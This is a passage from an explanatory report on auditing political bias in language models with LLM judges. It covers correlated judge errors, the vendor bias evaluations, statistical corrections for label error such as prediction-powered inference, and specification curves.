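Labels vary more across paraphrased prompts than across reruns of the same prompt, but paraphrases still share many errors. If the errors of Liu's prompts had been independent, a vote of nine prompts would have been right about 92% of the time. The actual vote of ten prompts was right around 80% of the time.

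### Panels of different models

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether models from different companies make different mistakes, using nine models from seven developers. The main task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

Kohli converted the overlap in errors into an effective number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between the errors of two judges:

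effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* – 1)*φ*)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. The same formula gives 1.7 votes for three judges and 2.0 for five. Adding more similar judges could not raise the total above 2.6.

On the main dataset, the panel was 72.0% accurate and the best single judge 71.8%. The nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel did 4.5 percentage points better than a judge picked at random. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But the best judge was not the same model on every dataset, and nobody can identify it without human labels. A panel is therefore safer than choosing a single judge when an auditor has no human labels, but an auditor who has them may do as well or better by picking the most accurate labeller.

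Combining models from different companies made little difference. The error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Rewording the prompt, reversing the labels or raising the temperature barely changed the effective number of votes, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.9.

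The shared mistakes also favoured one label. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and about half of their labels on those items were "contradiction", the correct label for only 16.5% of the dataset. If the judges in a political audit all tended to label hedged replies "negative", and the audited model hedged more about one party, voting would not remove the resulting bias.

Weighting the votes did not solve the problem. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without human labels. On the main dataset, it lowered accuracy to 70.7%. Such a method can treat an error as correct when the judges share it.

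These items were often ambiguous even to people, so some overlap is unsurprising. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar result. The median verdict of three or four judges was not clearly more accurate than the best single judge on any set of texts. On 83 items that Jev, a cheaper alternative to an LLM judge, had got wrong with high confidence, the median of three LLMs gave the same wrong answer 82 times. A few of the reference labels may be wrong, but the overlap is still large.

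Another option is to let judges debate before they vote. When Yang and colleagues paired a weak judge with a strong one for up to three rounds, accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points between the first round and the final decision. But their program recorded an unreadable first answer as "A" and did not log how often this happened, so some of the apparent gain may come from answers that became readable in later rounds. The same risk applies to any vote in which unreadable outputs receive a default label.

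### Three judges from three regions

Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, used a panel of LLM judges because a judge's political leanings can affect its labels. The judges were DeepSeek V4 Pro from China, Mistral Large 3 from the EU and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra from the US. None came from the developers of the audited models, GPT 5.4 mini and Grok 4.3. Each judge placed every reply on a five-point scale between two opposing positions, and a majority vote determined the label.

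The scale is adapted from IssueBench. Chalkidis moved the two intermediate points from 90% one-sided to 75%, so that replies with a clear but less extreme leaning would no longer count as neutral. This closes much of the gap in the original scale, but the scores are not directly comparable with those from IssueBench because the same reply can now receive a different label.

Agreement among the three judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.91 on replies to templated prompts, which insert a topic into a fixed sentence, and 0.82 on replies to prompts written by a language model. Chalkidis attributes the lower figure to more hedged replies. The model-written prompts also produced more neutral replies, and alpha falls when one label dominates, so part of the difference may come from the measure itself.

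Agreement was lowest on the war between Russia and Ukraine, with alphas of 0.60 and 0.72, and DeepSeek differed most from the other two. In a majority vote, the European and American judges decide the result whenever they agree. A panel of two Chinese judges and one European judge might have produced a different leaning. An auditor should therefore publish each judge's bias score as well as the combined one.

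Models from different countries can also make similar errors. In Kohli's test, the errors of Mistral Large 3 and an earlier DeepSeek model had a correlation of 0.56, one of the highest. Chalkidis acknowledges that nobody checked the panel's labels against human labels.

The main result concerns the elicitation prompts. Chalkidis compared 2,700 templated prompts with 2,700 written by Claude Opus 4.8, which had real user prompts as examples. Both sets covered the same six topics and three kinds of request, and the same judges labelled the replies. When the prompts were meant to be neutral, GPT 5.4 mini's average score was typically 0.48 points from neutral with templates and 0.07 with model-written prompts, on a scale from –2 to +2. Two topics accounted for 85% of the difference:

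| Topic and type of neutral request | Templated | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change: information | –1.63 | –0.39 |
| Climate change: opinion | –1.03 | –0.30 |
| Climate change: writing help | –1.56 | –0.06 |
| Russia–Ukraine: information | +0.79 | +0.06 |
| Russia–Ukraine: opinion | +1.16 | +0.26 |
| Russia–Ukraine: writing help | +1.36 | +0.02 |

Negative scores on climate change favour urgent action, while positive scores on the war favour Ukraine. Chalkidis attributes the difference mainly to the phrases inserted into the templates. One phrase was "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", which the model may have read as implying that the invasion was unjustified.

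Three human annotators judged the model-written prompts about as likely to come from a real user as prompts from actual chat logs, and the templated ones less likely. This is a good reason to prefer the lower scores, but one model wrote all the model-written prompts, so they may reflect how that model tends to phrase neutral questions. There were too few real prompts to measure the leaning they produce.

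The judges agreed more on the replies to templated prompts, and those prompts probably exaggerated the model's leaning. A panel can only improve the labelling of the replies it receives, so it can't correct a leading question.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic grade their own models

Both companies have published evaluations that use their own models as graders. Anthropic compared its grader with others, but neither company reports whether rewording the grading instructions would change the results.

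OpenAI's evaluation, published in October 2025, has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking grades each reply on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the slant of the question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
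- covering one legitimate viewpoint more than another
- refusing a political question without good reason

OpenAI's grader gives each reply an overall score from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models. OpenAI's reference replies, written to illustrate objectivity, also scored above zero. OpenAI does not publish the reference replies' score, so readers can't tell how much of a model's score of 0.1 reflects bias and how much reflects a strict grader.

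OpenAI revised the grading instructions repeatedly but did not report its grader's agreement with another grader. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the audited models, so it graded its own replies.

Anthropic's evaluation, published in November 2025, uses 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the model helps both sides equally well, whether it acknowledges opposing perspectives and whether it refuses. Anthropic then compared the six audited models' scores with those from two other graders:

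| Measure | Correlation with Claude Opus 4.1's scores | Correlation with GPT-5's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | above 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Opposing perspectives | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Refusals | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Sonnet agreed more closely with another Claude model than with GPT-5 on every measure. With only six models, these correlations are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.86 runs from about 0.16 to 0.98. Some of the 92% agreement with GPT-5 on individual pairs would also be expected by chance. If both graders called about 90% of pairs even-handed, they would agree on 82% by chance, and the chance-corrected agreement would be about 0.56.

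Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that, on a subsample of 250 prompts, the graders' even-handedness scores differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one reply sounded helpful but avoided the request, or one side got a more persuasive answer. Both graders had the same instructions, which evidently allowed two readings. Adding a rule on evasive replies would probably reduce this disagreement more than adding a third grader.

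Claude's grade came from the probability it gave each answer, while GPT-5 returned only an answer, so Anthropic had to choose a cut-off for Claude. According to its published code repository, Anthropic lowered the cut-off for opposing perspectives from 0.5 to 0.1 to match GPT-5 better. The agreement between the two graders on that measure therefore results partly from this adjustment.

Anthropic still reports on political even-handedness, which has a section in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In October 2026 the company announced a score of 99% for its Claude 5.5 models, up from 94–95% for the Claude models in the 2025 evaluation. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run news site, the pages the site retrieved did not state the grader, the number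 of pairs or a margin of error. Without knowing whether the grader changed, readers can't attribute the rise to the models alone.

The site also ran its own test of two of these models, with a judge from outside Anthropic. The judge rated 34 to 36 of 36 pairs even-handed. For 34 of 36, the 95% interval is 82–98%, so a test of this size can hardly confirm or refute a claim of 99%. The test also used a different design.

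### Dropping replies on which the labels conflict

An auditor can get more accurate labels by keeping only the replies on which every prompt or model agrees. In Kohli's test, the nine judges were right on 90.9% of the items where they were unanimous and 63.1% of the rest. But they were unanimous on only 319 of 1,000 items, so this filter would have discarded about two-thirds of the data.

The deleted items are not a random sample. The judges in that test disagreed more on items that people also disagreed about, although the correlation was modest (0.30). In a political audit, hedged replies are likely to be deleted first, leaving mainly blunt or purely factual ones.

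This can even reverse the result. In the following invented audit, the labellers agree on every openly positive or factual reply and conflict on every hedged one. Careful readers would label the hedged replies negative:

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Openly positive replies | 20 | 20 |
| Factual, neutral replies | 40 | 70 |
| Hedged, mildly critical replies | 40 | 10 |
| Average score, all replies | –0.20 | +0.10 |
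| Average score without hedged replies | +0.33 | +0.22 |

The model favours Party B by 0.30 when all the replies are included, but appears to favour Party A by 0.11 after the auditor drops the conflicting ones. The model's main bias was its frequent mild criticism of Party A, which the exclusion rule removed from the data.

Audits drop enough data for this to matter. Faulborn and colleagues dropped about a third of theirs. An audit should report the share of replies it dropped for each party, and the bias score with and without the dropped replies.

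It is better to keep the conflicting replies in the audit and have people review them. People should also check a sample of the unanimous labels, since about 9% of those were wrong in Kohli's test. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies a similar idea to fact-checking. It estimates when judges are likely to miss the same false claims, and sends the riskiest unanimous approvals for a further check against evidence.

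## Computing a bias score that allows for label error

Voting and averaging don't remove errors that the labellers share, so the measured gap between parties can still be wrong. A few hundred human reference labels can show how often the labeller errs for each party, which lets the auditor correct the bias score without correcting every label.

### How label error changes a gap

Take the simplest bias score, the difference between two parties in the share of negative replies. For each party, the measured share depends on three quantities:

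- *p*, the true share of negative replies (those that people would label negative)
- *s*, the labeller's *sensitivity*, the share of truly negative replies that it labels negative
- *f*, its *false-positive rate*, the share of all other replies that it labels negative

measured share = *ps* + (1 – *p*)*f*

Suppose *s* is 0.85 and *f* is 0.10 for both parties, and the true shares are 30% for Party A and 20% for Party B:

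Party A: 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.325

Party B: 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.25

The labeller turns a true gap of 10 percentage points into one of 7.5. Subtracting one party's formula from the other's shows why:

measured gap = (*s* – *f*) × true gap

Both measured shares are too high, but the gap between them is too small. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the measured share is too high when the true share is below *f* / (*f* + 1 – *s*), which is 40% here, and too low when the true share is above it.

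Equal error rates can shrink a gap, but they can't create one, and they can't reverse one as long as *s* is larger than *f*. Unequal error rates can do both. Suppose the true share is 20% for both parties and *s* is 0.85 for both, but *f* is 0.12 for Party A and 0.05 for Party B:

Party A: 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.12 = 0.266

Party B: 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.21

The audit now reports a gap of 5.6 points where none exists. When the true shares are equal, the size of the false gap is:

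false gap = *p* × (difference in *s*) + (1 – *p*) × (difference in *f*)

Most replies in a typical audit are not negative, so 1 – *p* is large, and a difference in the false-positive rate *f* distorts the bias score more than an equal difference in sensitivity *s*. The 7-point difference in *f* creates a gap of 5.6 points, while a 7-point difference in *s* would create a gap of 1.4 points. An auditor who checks only whether the labeller detects criticism of both parties equally well will miss the larger source of error.

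### Inverting the formula

If the auditor knows *s* and *f*, solving the first formula for *p* recovers the true share:

*p* = (measured share – *f*) / (*s* – *f*)

For Party A in the first example, this gives (0.325 – 0.10) / 0.75 = 0.30. The correction is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges, as does *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

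*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a good example of how to report it. GPT-5.4 judged whether comments by different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, it correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, so *s* was 0.87 and *f* was 0.03. The researchers used these rates to correct results from 65,704 pairs. For the confidence intervals, they resampled whole papers and varied the two error rates, because 164 pairs give only rough estimates of them. They state their main assumption, that the error rates are the same for all the pairs.

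That assumption is the one most likely to fail in a political audit, because labellers can err more often for one side. If an auditor pools the human labels for both parties in the second example and uses the average *f* of 0.085, the corrected gap is 0.056 / (0.85 – 0.085) = 0.073, so the correction enlarges a false gap from 5.6 points to 7.3. Using each party's own rates gives 20% for both and a gap of zero.

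*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem in real data. On a set of biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw labels of two judge models put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting the results with the same error rates for both models widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with intervals that firmly excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the intervals became too wide to be useful because the judges could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

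Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J (*s* – *f*) for each group, along with the difference between the groups. A difference in J is a clear warning against using the same *s* and *f* for both groups, but Fiedler acknowledges that equal values do not justify doing so. For example, *s* and *f* could be 0.92 and 0.12 for Party A and 0.85 and 0.05 for Party B. J is 0.80 for both, yet if the true share were 20% for each party, the measured shares would be 28% for Party A and 21% for Party B. An auditor should therefore compare *s* and *f* separately.

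Dividing by *s* – *f* also magnifies random error, sometimes so much that the auditor would do better to ignore the labeller and average the human labels. If machine labels are unlimited and the labeller is equally accurate on negative and other replies, the correction is more precise than the human labels alone only when the labeller's accuracy is above a threshold. By Lee and colleagues' formula, that threshold is about 85% when half the replies are negative, 89% when a fifth are, and 93% when a tenth are. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough.

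### Subtracting the average error

*Prediction-powered inference* is easier to apply to scores that run from –1 to +1. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for any study that combines a few reliable measurements with many machine predictions. To estimate an average, it measures the labeller's average error on the replies that people checked and subtracts it from the average of all the labels:

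corrected average = (average label, all replies) – (average of label minus human label, checked replies)

Take the earlier example in which people labelled 200 replies about each party. The labeller's average error was –0.06 for Party A and 0 for Party B. Suppose the whole audit has 5,000 replies about each party:

| | Party A | Party B | Gap in favour of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average label, all replies | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
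| Average error, checked replies | –0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Corrected average | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Half of the reported gap came from the labeller. The 95% interval has to allow for chance in both the small sample and the full set:

margin = 1.96 √( sum over both parties of (variance of errors / *n* + variance of labels / *N*) )

Here *n* is the number of checked replies per party and *N* the number of replies in the audit. In each party's sample, 20 of the 200 labels were wrong by one step, so the variance of the errors is about 0.10. If about three in ten labels are not neutral, the variance of the labels is about 0.3. This gives:

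margin = 1.96 √( 2 × 0.10/200 + 2 × 0.3/5,000 ) = 0.066

The corrected gap is therefore 0.06, with an interval from about −0.01 to 0.13, so the audited model may not favour either party. The uncorrected labels would have given a gap of 0.12 with an interval from 0.10 to 0.14, which looks more precise but excludes the better, corrected estimate.

The machine labels still reduce the margin, which would be about 0.11 with the 400 human labels alone. Without the machine labels, people would have to label roughly 540 replies per party to match the 0.066. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the checked sample, so collecting more replies from the audited model would hardly help, but checking 800 replies per party would reduce the margin to about 0.04.

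The correction depends on three assumptions:

- The checked replies are a random sample of each party's replies in this audit, not a set borrowed from another one.
- The auditor fixed the labeller and its prompt without using these human labels.
- The human labels are correct. If the annotators lean the same way as the labeller, the lean stays in the corrected score.

The formula for the margin also assumes that replies are independent, so an audit with many replies about each politician should instead use a bootstrap that resamples politicians rather than individual replies.

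Poor machine labels can make the original method less precise than human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the labeller a weight, λ, that depends on how well its labels predict the human ones:

corrected average = (average human label) + λ × (average label, all replies – average label, checked replies)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the labeller. In Fiedler's biology test, this version got the direction of the difference right but estimated its size at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler concludes that auditors should treat every estimate with caution when the judge is that poor.

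### Correcting for an uneven sample

Auditors often check a larger share of the replies with rare labels, which breaks the first assumption. In an earlier example, a labeller marked 800 of 1,000 replies about Party A as neutral, 150 as positive and 50 as negative, and people checked 50 replies under each label. They rejected 20 of the 50 negative labels. Suppose two of the 50 checked replies labelled neutral were really negative, and none of the 50 labelled positive were.

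Among the 150 checked replies, the labeller called 50 negative and people called 32 negative, so the labeller overstated the negative share by 12 percentage points. Subtracting this error from the measured share of 5% gives –7%, which is impossible. Inverting the formula with error rates from the same unweighted sample gives –16%.

*Design-based supervised learning* avoids this by weighting each checked reply by its chance of selection. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each label with an adjusted one:

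adjusted label = prediction + (human label – prediction) / π

Here π is the probability that the auditor selected the reply for checking. Replies that nobody checked keep their prediction. In the simplest version, the prediction is the labeller's own label, with 1 for negative and 0 for anything else. People checked all 50 replies labelled "negative", so π is 1 and the 20 mistakes lower the count by 20. They checked only one in 16 of those labelled "neutral", so each of the two missed negatives adds 16:

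(50 – 20 + 2 × 16) / 1,000 = 6.2%

This estimate is plausible but imprecise, because about half of it comes from two replies. With 2 out of 50, the 95% interval for the true share is about 4% to 14%. The auditor could narrow it by checking more neutral replies, but has already checked every negative label.

The full method trains a second model to predict the human label from the labeller's output and any other information about the reply. It splits the data so that no model predicts the label of a reply it was trained on. The correction works even if the predictions are badly biased, provided the auditor knows each reply's probability π of being selected for human checking and π is never zero. An auditor who checks only replies labelled negative violates this condition, because π is zero for replies labelled neutral.

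Egami and colleagues also simulated labels that were 90% accurate and found that, without correction, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. In a test on real data, they used labels that were 78% accurate to estimate the share of misinformation in a set of texts, and the uncorrected estimates were off by 9 points on average. With 100 human labels, the correction removed this bias and had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone.

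### How often labelling choices reverse a finding

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often label errors lead to a wrong conclusion. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 tasks from published social science, with five to seven prompts per task. Like a bias score that measures the gap between two parties, the 2,361 hypotheses they tested compared two groups of texts. For example, one tested whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if using machine labels instead of human labels changed whether a difference was statistically significant, or changed its direction.

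| Outcome | How often |
|---|---|
| Wrong conclusion, most accurate models | about 31% |
| Wrong conclusion, smallest models | about 50% |
| Real difference reversed by accident | 4–16%, depending on the model |
| Real difference that some choice of model and prompt would reverse | 68.3% |
| False difference that some choice would produce | 94.4% |
| Real difference that some choice would hide | 98.1% |

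The last three figures describe what a dishonest researcher could achieve by trying every combination, including models with only a billion parameters. With just the seven best models, the researcher could still produce a false difference in 69.7% of cases and hide a real one in 68.1%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. Some wrong conclusions were also near the threshold for significance, where a small change in the labels can change the conclusion. But GPT-4o found a difference in about 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none, even though its overall error rate was among the lowest.

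Baumann and colleagues report that the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the variation in errors that their analysis could explain. Wording may still matter, because the analysis recorded only whether a prompt contained examples and whether it was detailed. The analysis also explained only 15% of the total variation, and it included each prompt's accuracy as a separate factor, which would absorb much of the effect of a better prompt.

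They also tested statistical corrections, including the method by Egami and colleagues. The corrections greatly reduced false findings but raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. Using human labels alone worked better on average, and 1,000 of them reduced the share of wrong conclusions to about 20%. In an audit, missing a real difference is less harmful than reporting a false one, as long as the report calls the result inconclusive rather than proof of neutrality.

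An auditor can benefit from a convenient prompt without intending to deceive. Suppose the audited model has no bias and ten reasonable prompts give gaps that vary randomly around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The largest of the ten gaps will average about 0.046. If the auditor reports only that prompt, readers will see a bias that the choice of prompt created. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models and prompts before the analysis, registering that choice publicly, and reporting every combination tried.

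### Reporting the score under every reasonable prompt

A *specification curve* shows a result under every defensible set of choices. The auditor lists the choices, computes the bias score for each combination, and plots the scores from lowest to highest with their intervals. A panel below the plot shows which choices produced each score. This invented curve, written as a table, combines two questions, two labellers and two ways of handling refusals:

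| Question in the prompt | Labeller | Refusals | Gap in favour of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's attitude | 2 | Left out | –0.01 |
| Writer's attitude | 1 | Left out | 0.01 |
| Writer's attitude | 2 | Neutral | 0.02 |
| Writer's attitude | 1 | Neutral | 0.03 |
| Favourable content | 2 | Left out | 0.09 |
| Favourable content | 1 | Left out | 0.10 |
| Favourable content | 2 | Neutral | 0.12 |
| Favourable content | 1 | Neutral | 0.13 |

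Seven of the eight scores favour Party B, but their size depends mainly on the question. The scores jump from 0.03 to 0.09 where the question changes. Changing the question shifts the gap by about 0.10, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 for changing the labeller and 0.02 or 0.03 for changing the treatment of refusals. The audit therefore has two results. The model's replies contain more favourable material about Party B, but the writer's attitude hardly differs between the parties. These results belong on separate curves, because their average would describe neither.

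The share of seven out of eight is not a probability either, because all eight scores come from the same replies and an auditor could raise the share by adding near-copies of the prompts that favour Party B. In a permutation test, which is more informative, the auditor randomly reassigns the politicians to the two parties, recomputes the whole curve, and repeats this many times to see how often chance alone produces a curve as one-sided as the real one.

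Crainic, Yee and Koh applied this approach to simulated survey answers in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They had six language models answer three questions from a 2024 US election survey as if they were voters, varying the persona, question framing, temperature and other choices. Their curves therefore measure elicitation sensitivity rather than labelling sensitivity, but the method is the same.

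The simulated Democrats and Republicans differed in the expected direction in 95% of specifications on two questions and 83% on the third. On gun control, the framing of the question mattered most, explaining 16% of the variation in answers compared with 6.5% for the choice of model. On the other questions, the choice of model mattered most. An auditor therefore can't assume that a choice with little effect on one topic will have little effect on another. The direction of the party gap was also more reliable than its size, because on well-posed questions the simulated gaps were about 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as the real ones.

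Every prompt on a curve should label the same replies. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), an audit of decisions by language models, a change in the instructions seemed to affect racial groups differently, but the difference came from the mix of applications. When the researchers compared the same applications under each wording, the estimated difference was –0.01 rating points, with an interval from –0.07 to +0.06.

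If human labels are available, a second curve showing corrected scores is worth plotting. The raw scores can differ because each prompt leads to different errors, but the corrections move them all towards the score the human labels would give. Any remaining spread should be small enough for chance to explain. If it isn't, the human-labelled sample may not be random, or the auditor may have tuned some of the prompts on it. This works only for prompts that give the model the same question the annotators answered.

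### When a verdict survives flipped labels

A bias verdict can hold even when many labels change. If a rewording moves a share *r* of each party's labels by one step, the gap changes by at most 2*r*, and only if every flip lowers one party's labels and raises the other's. A gap of 0.10 therefore survives 4% of flips whatever their direction. With 17% of flips, the direction decides the outcome:

change in the gap = (B's upward flips – B's downward flips) – (A's upward flips – A's downward flips)

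Suppose 9% of Party A's labels move up and 8% move down, while 8% of Party B's move up and 9% move down. Then 17% of the labels have changed, but the gap between the parties has moved by only 0.02.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tested whether labels changed more often in some of its comparison groups than in others. The researchers had a judge model check 500 citations a second time with identical prompts but different tools, and about 17% of the verdicts changed. The rate did not differ significantly between the study's four conditions, but each condition had only about 62 citations in each of two periods, so the researchers claim only "no detectable differentiality at this power". By a rough calculation, a test of that size would miss a difference of less than about 13 percentage points between two conditions more than half the time. An audit would need nearly 900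 replies per party to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

Changing the labeller can affect some findings more than others. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment, scored the same models with two judges and got almost identical rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But in one set of 24 tests for a difference between treatment and control conversations, 22 were significant with the first judge and 12 with the second, and the two judges' results matched on only 14. The researchers therefore stand by the ranking but treat the effect sizes as specific to the first judge. By analogy, changing the labeller may overturn the finding that model X favours Party B but not the finding that it favours Party B more than model Y does.

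*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found a similar pattern in essay marking. The judges differed greatly in severity, but adjusting for this changed no ranking by more than chance could explain. The differences in severity were not visible in the correlations, which ranged only from 0.47 to 0.56 across the judges.

### Errors at the ends of a rating scale

The second *CoMPASS* judge rarely gave the lowest score, 0, so its average for control conversations was 1.21, compared with 0.29 for the first judge. This affected the Claude models most, since their control scores had been lowest. Their higher control scores left less room for a difference between control and treatment, and the measured effects for both Claude models became negative.

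The limits of a scale can also make a fair labeller look biased. *Systematic Measurement Error on Bounded Scales*, a teaching page on measurement, explains that a hard limit cuts off part of the true distribution and shifts the average. Suppose a labeller rates replies from 1 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable), and random error makes 10% of its ratings one step too high and 10% one step too low, whichever party the reply is about. If every reply about Party A deserves a 3, the errors cancel and the average stays at 3. If every reply about Party B deserves a 5, the labeller can't give a 6, so only the downward errors remain and the average falls to 4.9. Compared with human ratings, the labeller appears biased against Party B, but replies about Party A would also average 4.9 if they all deserved a 5.

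To separate the two explanations, an auditor can compare replies that people gave the same rating. If the labeller is harsher on Party B even among replies that people rated 3, the limit of the scale isn't the cause. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which studied how earlier scores in a prompt affect a judge's ratings, made a similar check. Ratings seemed to fall further when they started close to the maximum of 5, as expected from a ceiling effect. But they also fell by 0.23 on average on tasks where they did not start near the maximum, so the ceiling could not be the whole explanation.

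A scale with three labels has the same problem, because only "neutral" leaves room for error in both directions. Prediction-powered inference corrects the resulting error in the gap between parties, whether or not its cause is political, because it subtracts each party's average error. The auditor still needs to know the cause to decide what to fix, since hiding the politicians' names will not help if the error comes from the limits of the scale.
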